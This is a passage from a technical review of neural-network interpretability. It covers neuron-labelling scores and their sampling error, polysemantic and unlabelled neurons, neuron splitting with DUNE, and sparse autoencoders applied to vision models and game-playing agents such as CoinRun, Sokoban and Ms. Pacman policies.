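Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests based on generated images also fail to penalize labels that are too narrow. To test the label "school bus", the generator draws only school buses, so the label's score doesn't drop if the neuron also responds to lemons. Such a test can show that a concept activates the neuron, but finding out what else activates it requires a broad collection of real inputs.

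The researchers also measured how reliably each score ranks correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, compared with 0.81 for intersection over union, 0.76 for the AUC in *CoSy* and 0.67 for the share of strongest inputs. Some of the neurons tested were in output layers, where each neuron responds to a single class by design, so these figures may be too optimistic for earlier layers.

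### Sampling error and sets of labels

Even a sound score can pick the wrong label if the images are an unlucky sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large this error can be. With m candidate labels and a permitted probability δ of being wrong, every label's measured score lies within

√( ln(2m/δ) / (2n) )

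of its true value. For a score based on how often neuron and concept agree, n is the number of images. For intersection over union, only images that activate the neuron or show the concept count towards n.

With 1,000 candidates, a 5% error probability and 500 such images, the margin is 0.10. Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 is much smaller, but its score counts pixels, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Reducing the margin to 0.04 would take about 3,300 images. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 20,000 words would raise the margin only from 0.10 to 0.12. These are worst-case limits, and the actual error is usually smaller.

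Yan and colleagues also proposed giving each neuron a set of labels instead of one. Their method draws 100 random samples of the original images, with repeats allowed, and labels the neuron on each sample. It then adds labels to the set, most frequent first, until they account for at least 95 of the 100 results. The set contains the correct label with a guaranteed probability if that label is among the candidates and its true score is clearly the highest.

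In tests on a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels changed less between collections than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A stable label can still be wrong. If the list of possible labels contains "clock" but not "curve", a method might label a curve detector "clock" every time.

### What stands in the way on policies

Nobody appears to have published free-text labels for single neurons in a policy that receives images. Jiang and colleagues came closest with their formulas for neurons in agents that receive numbers, and Ahmed and colleagues used a fixed list of names to label features of robot policies. Any claim about how well the free-text methods would work on game frames is therefore an inference from how those methods operate.

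The small size of the frames is one likely obstacle. An activation in layer 2b of the CoinRun network depends on at most 24×24 pixels, and enlarging such a patch gives a blurred picture unlike the photographs that most labelling models were trained on. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that cropping harms Describe-and-Dissect even on ordinary photographs, because many crops are hard to interpret. Showing the labelling model the whole frame with the region marked, as MILAN does, might work better.

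An image generator prompted for a buzzsaw may draw a realistic saw in a workshop. If a CoinRun neuron doesn't respond to that image, the label could still be correct, because the neuron may depend on a few pixels of the game's own drawing. The game's program is a better generator because it can put the original buzzsaw anywhere in a frame. The game's exact object masks would also let researchers calculate a correlation over thousands of ordinary frames without relying on a model like SigLIP. An agent like MAIA could use a level editor in place of its image tools.

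Neurons that encode position are harder to label, because CLIP-Dissect and LINE both reduce a neuron's map to a single number. This would discard most of what the Sokoban agent's path channels represent. The average of a box-right channel, for example, shows roughly how many pushes to the right the agent has planned, but not where.

Some labels also refer to things that no single frame shows. A box that the Sokoban agent is about to push looks the same as any other box. A captioning model would need the frames before and after each activation, or a written record of the game state, to produce the label "the agent will push this box right". It would also need examples of strongly negative activations, since some channels in the Sokoban and Heist agents carry their information in negative values.

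Labels about value are easy to get wrong even when the state is fully known. Jiang and colleagues found that neuron 60 of their Blackjack agent matches a total of 20 or 21 without a usable ace when the dealer shows a 10, with a score of 0.60. They label it a neuron for "almost-lost situations", but 20 and 21 are the best totals a player can have, even against a 10, so the label contradicts the formula it is meant to explain. Comparing the neuron's activation with the agent's value estimate or the hands' results would have revealed the mistake.

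Yan and colleagues calculate their error margins by assuming that each image is an independent random draw. Consecutive game frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from a few games may contain no more information than a few hundred independent ones. Taking one frame from each of many games would come much closer to meeting that assumption.

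## Neurons that respond to several things or to nothing nameable

Every labelling method leaves some neurons unlabelled. Network Dissection found no label for 61% of the neurons in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, and Taufeeque and colleagues still had 21 unlabelled channels after examining the Sokoban agent by hand. How to treat an unlabelled neuron depends on why it has no label.

### Why a neuron may have no label

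The neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and superposition is the usual explanation for this. Suppose a layer has only four neurons and represents each feature by activating two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer has room for six features:

| Feature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
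| Grass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Window | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron A responds to cat faces, car fronts and clocks, so no single label fits it. The next layer can still tell these features apart. A neuron there can detect cat faces with weights of +1 from A and B and −1 from C and D. It receives 2 for a cat face, −2 for a wheel and 0 for each of the other features. But if a cat face and a wheel appear together, all four neurons are active and the detector receives 0. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together.

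Other unlabelled neurons respond to one specific thing that isn't in the list of concepts, such as vertical rails, which Broden lacks. A neuron may also have a function that isn't visual, like the Sokoban channels for future moves. Or it may be inactive. Other neurons may also carry the same information, in which case the network can work well even if this neuron's response is weak or muddled.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
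|---|---|
| Several features in superposition | The activating patches form separate groups, different earlier neurons drive each group, and combinations of neurons fit the concepts better than single neurons do |
| Missing concept | The activating inputs share one property, and that property also predicts the activation on new inputs |
| Non-visual function | Future actions or the value estimate predict the activation better than visible objects do |
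| Inactivity | The neuron stays at zero on a broad sample that includes rare situations |
| Redundancy | Removing the neuron alone does little, but removing it together with similar neurons does far more damage |

More than one explanation can apply to the same neuron. In a policy, researchers should also check where on the screen each response occurs. For example, the two things that activate CoinRun's coin feature never appear in the same place, so later layers can tell them apart by their location, without the other neurons that superposition requires.

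### Whether nameable neurons matter more

If the neurons with clear labels did most of the work, researchers could safely ignore the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a related idea in image classifiers. They scored each neuron by how strongly it prefers one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

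Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average across all other classes. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The researchers then set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much worse the network performed on test images.

In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

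These results concern preference for a class, and a neuron can have little such preference while still responding to something nameable. A curve detector, for example, might have an average activation of 1.2 for its preferred class and 1.0 for the rest. Its selectivity would then be 0.2/2.2 = 0.09, as low as that of many neurons nobody can describe. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not examine selectivity for features such as curves. That kind of selectivity seems to matter in early layers. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites an experiment in which removing filters that prefer a particular edge orientation did more harm than removing unselective filters.

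The main reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, looked at accuracy on single classes instead of overall accuracy. Removing the neuron for beds from a scene-trained AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because a few borderline photographs will always be classified differently after a removal. But with 200 test photographs per class, a 10-point drop is a net loss of 20 correct answers, which is hard to attribute to chance alone.

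The same experiments also measured how well each neuron matched a concept in Broden. Removing neurons with a better match tended to do more damage to the worst-hit class, though this relationship was less clear than the one for class selectivity. Removing neurons with a poor match did more damage to overall accuracy. In VGG-16, however, Bau and colleagues found that neurons important for many scenes tended to match concepts better. These two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because the networks and measures differ, but neither supports a general rule that unlabelled neurons matter less.

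Redundancy complicates all of these experiments. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up by Amjad and colleagues that confirmed the result for single neurons, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many neurons together. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* mentions that removing two neurons together often does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, as one would expect if each can partly replace the other. The damage also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. Morcos and colleagues found that setting a neuron to its average did more damage than setting it to zero.

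They also found that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on the true labels. If policies behave similarly, agents that have memorised a few levels would also depend most on individual neurons. According to the diversity hypothesis, these agents have the least interpretable features, so unlabelled neurons would be more important in the agents that have the most of them.

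### Scoring how mixed a neuron is

Before splitting a neuron, a researcher needs to know whether its responses really fall into separate groups. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score for this and applied it to a ResNet-50 classifier. For each neuron, they took the 50 image patches that activate it most, converted them into lists of numbers with CLIP, and sorted them into two to five clusters. They then calculated three scores:

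- S measures how far apart the clusters are compared with the distances within them.
- Q measures how well the clusters agree with the photographs' class labels.
- D measures how clearly each cluster has a name of its own. It is the difference between the cluster's best and second-best match among 1,602 phrases, averaged over the clusters.

Each score can be above zero by chance, so the method compares it with scores from randomised data. If a score is z standard deviations above the random average, its calibrated value is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated values. A neuron whose three scores all equal the random average gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If its scores are 2, 1 and 0 standard deviations above the average, it gets 0.88 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.32.

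Neurons in the network's last block generally scored higher on the index than those in the block before. The patches for one high-scoring neuron fell into two nearly equal groups, column-like structures and foliage. A lower-scoring neuron responded consistently to dog faces. For the last block, the index separated real neurons from randomised data with an AUC of 0.987.

Gupta and Kumar describe the baseline for S as a random rotation of all the patches' positions in CLIP's space. S depends only on distances, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the rotated data should get the same score as the original and the calibrated value should stay at 0.5. But they report that S alone separates real from random data perfectly. Either the experiment used a different baseline from the one described, or something else went wrong. The baseline for Q doesn't have this problem, because it shuffles the cluster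 assignments and so breaks their link to the class labels.

The rankings are also unstable. The ranking from 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ranking from 50, and D scores computed with a different text model had a correlation of about 0.21 with the original scores. Patches from later layers also show more of each object, so their clusters may match class labels better even if the neurons are no more mixed than those in earlier layers.

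Gupta and Kumar also edited images for ten high-scoring neurons. Replacing the most activating patch in an image with another from the same cluster raised the activation slightly, while replacing it with one from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as confirmation that the clusters are real. But a neuron that responds to both columns and foliage should respond strongly to either, so the drop is puzzling. It may come from pasting a patch into unsuitable surroundings, in which case the experiment is better evidence about the effect of context than about the neuron's two meanings.

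### Splitting one neuron into several

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) divide a neuron according to which neurons in the previous layer activate it. They assume that different concepts reach the same neuron through different earlier neurons.

First, it collects the positions where the neuron is most active across a large set of images. Second, it calculates how much each earlier neuron contributes at each of these positions. If W is the neuron's list of weights and q the list of earlier activations, the contributions are

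c = W ⊙ q

The program scales every list c to length 1, so that only its pattern matters, and then groups similar lists into clusters. The clustering algorithm determines the number of clusters itself.

Third, the program replaces the neuron with one subunit per cluster and divides the neuron's incoming weights among them. If an earlier neuron contributes clearly more to one cluster than to the others, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If several clusters tie for the largest contribution, their subunits split the weight, and if no cluster stands out, all subunits get equal parts. Fourth, the program adds the subunits' outputs together. Because the divided weights add up to the original ones, the sum exactly equals the neuron's original output, and the rest of the network works as before.

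Suppose a neuron has weights (3, 4, 1), and the three earlier neurons have activations of (2, 0, 1) for a dog and (0, 1.5, 1) for a car. The contributions are (6, 0, 1) and (0, 6, 1), so both objects give the neuron a total of 7. The first earlier neuron matters only for dogs, the second only for cars, and the third equally for both. The method therefore creates these subunits:

| | Weights | Output for dog | Output for car |
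|---|---|---|---|
| Dog subunit | (3, 0, 0.5) | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Car subunit | (0, 4, 0.5) | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Sum | (3, 4, 1) | 7 | 7 |

Any division of the weights, even a random one, would give an exact sum, so exactness is not evidence that the subunits are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues therefore compared DUNE with a random division. Their coherence score measures how similar the network's representations are for the 100 images that activate a unit most. Another score measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, expressed as a correlation multiplied by 100. The table also includes Matching Pursuit, one of the strongest sparse autoencoders in their comparison.

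| Network | Units | Coherence | Prediction from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 | Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 | Unchanged |
| DINOv2 | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | Unchanged |
| DINOv2 | Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | Original neurons | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | Unchanged |
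| ConvNeXt V2 | Matching Pursuit | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7% |

On DINOv2, a vision transformer, DUNE does far better than the random division, so the pattern of contributions contains information about concepts. It does much less well on ConvNeXt V2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. The images that most activate each subunit are more alike than those that most activate the original neuron, but a single concept predicts the subunit's activation hardly any better than the neuron's. Three vision-language models that judged the top images ranked DUNE fourth of six methods on this network. The exact sum also helps little here, because Matching Pursuit loses almost no accuracy.

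The subunits can help with editing. In a captioning model, Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from the description of an image. DUNE's best setting removed the object from 69% of captions and kept 56% of the other objects, compared with 55% and 41% for the best setting with the original neurons.

But DUNE describes how a neuron's activation arises, and later layers of the unedited network receive only the sum of the subunits. The method could also split a neuron that has a single meaning. For example, InceptionV1's horizontal line detector receives input from different colour neurons depending on the hues on either side of the line, so DUNE might divide it into a separate line detector for each pair of hues.

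So far the method covers fully connected layers and 1×1 convolutions, but the policies in the earlier sections mostly use wider filters. A wider filter is also a weighted sum, so dividing its weights would still be exact. The clusters would then depend on position as well as on the earlier neurons, so a coin on the left of the patch might end up in a different cluster from a coin on the right.

### Looking for directions instead of neurons

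If features are in superposition, splitting neurons one at a time misses the point, since each feature belongs to a combination of neurons. The superposition hypothesis says that a layer's activations x are a sum of a few feature directions out of a large number:

x = Σ_j a_j f_j

where most of the strengths a_j are zero at any moment. In the four-neuron example, the direction for "cat face" is (1, 1, 0, 0).

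A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions from recorded activations alone. Its encoder converts x into a longer list of feature strengths z, which are zero or positive, and its decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = Σ_j z_j d_j, where the d's are learned directions. Leaving out constants, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises active features. To rebuild (1, 1, 0, 0) from single neurons, the autoencoder needs two features with a strength of 1 each, giving a penalty of 2λ. If it has learned the cat-face direction, scaled to length 1, it needs only one feature with a strength of √2, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours directions that match whole features. However, it can't resolve cases such as (1, 1, 1, 1), which could mean a cat face and a wheel, a car front and a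 window, or a clock and grass, all with the same penalty.

In InceptionV1, Gorton's autoencoder recovered curve features at angles that the ten curve detectors miss. Most newer work is on vision transformers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on CLIP's image network and on DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature they found also responded to Brazilian pictures, but in ImageNet it responded most strongly to lamps. Another CLIP feature responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes.

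Stevens and colleagues tested some features by changing them. An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, so they saved the error and added it back after the edit:

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

If nobody changes a feature, x̂′ equals x̂ and the network receives its original activations, so any difference in the output must come from the edit. Changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. Suppressing a feature for sand or grass removed that material from the network's map of a scene and left the rest unchanged.

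The results vary widely with the type of autoencoder. When Bağcı and colleagues compared autoencoders on DINOv2, coherence ranged from 19.3 to 56.9, and two types scored below the original neurons. A larger set of features is evidently not always easier to interpret.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can detect a bad autoencoder. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the features (3 of 3,200 in one case). The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is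 likely in real networks, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common.

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so the researchers trained autoencoders on language model activations with either the encoder or the decoder fixed at its random starting weights. In a looser version, the decoder's directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table shows results for one autoencoder type on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

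| Autoencoder | Variation explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature and a second use the description to predict which texts activate it. Accuracy was 0.87 for the partly random autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones, where guessing would give 0.5. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the network uses.

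Korznikov and colleagues call this a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against autoencoders. Their data also partly support autoencoders. Fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 for detecting concepts and 20 of 30 for editing.

The figure of 0.87 is also less surprising than it sounds, because the interpretability test depends on when a feature is active. The encoder determines that, and the versions with a random decoder still have a trained encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The looser version, which lets a decoder direction move until its cosine with its starting point is 0.8, can also learn a good deal. The learned component can be 0.6 times the direction's length, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about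 0.02 with any given feature. But when Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of about 0.31, the scores for concepts and editing fell only slightly, so the tests are still lenient.

For vision, the only evidence is visual inspection. The same team compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of a CLIP image network. Some trained features in two of the layers seemed to show clearer concepts, but many in the other two remained ambiguous. The autoencoders for the Heist agent also rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, although their features were no more specific to one object than the original channels were. The artificial data show that accurate reconstruction proves little.

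### Sparse features in a Pac-Man agent

In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) studied a more typical Atari agent, training 24 deep Q-networks to play *Ms. Pacman* and a sparse autoencoder for each. Each autoencoder used 2,048 features, 50 of them active at a time, to represent the 512 neurons of the last hidden layer, which comes after the convolutional layers.

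Between 70% and 85% of the features never became active in 2,500 games. In 17 of the 24 autoencoders, there were fewer active features than neurons, which would be surprising if the layer stored many more features than neurons. One possible reason is that many neurons were dormant, as Sokar and colleagues found in other DQN agents, but DuPlessie doesn't report how many.

DuPlessie inspected several features by hand and found that most of those that activated moderately often were interpretable, but a large minority were not. Feature 748 was most active when the player left the bottom-right corner after collecting a power-up. Removing it raised the network's ratings for moving down or right, so the feature normally makes the player less likely to turn back. Feature 63 was active both when the player was on the way to a power-up in the top-right corner and when the player was near a ghost it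 could eat.

DuPlessie considers feature 63 a failure of the autoencoder and finds it puzzling, because hundreds of unused features were available to separate the two situations. But in both situations the feature makes the player more likely to move right. For a network that outputs moves, the two may be equivalent, just as channel 73 of the Maze agent meant "go right" wherever the cheese was. The fixed number of active features, 50 per frame, may also have contributed. If only 15 to 30% of the 2,048 features are ever active, each of these must be active in 8 to 16% of frames on average to reach 50. DuPlessie regards features active in more than roughly 10% of frames as unlikely to be interpretable.

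The agents' average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points, and those whose autoencoders had a moderate number of active features tended to play best. The curve DuPlessie fitted explains a third of the variation among 24 agents, so it's too early to use the number of active features as a measure of an agent's quality.

### Leaving neurons unlabelled

Researchers can also leave some neurons unlabelled and report how many. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for the Sokoban agent, leaving 22% of its neurons unlabelled. This approach avoids labels that fit only by chance and shows readers how much of the network the explanation leaves out.

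The share of unlabelled neurons means little unless the labelling rule is also stated. Lowering Network Dissection's threshold from 0.04 to 0.015 would cut that share in AlexNet's first layer from 86% to 17% without revealing anything new about the neurons.

Inactive neurons should have their own category, because counting them with the others can make an important neuron look negligible. In Norton's Pong agent, the neuron with an unclear function makes up less than 2% of its layer but a third of the active neurons. Researchers can measure how much the active unlabelled neurons matter by removing them all at once and comparing the damage with the damage from removing the same number of labelled neurons. Removing them one at a time could miss the effect, because redundant neurons can compensate for each other.
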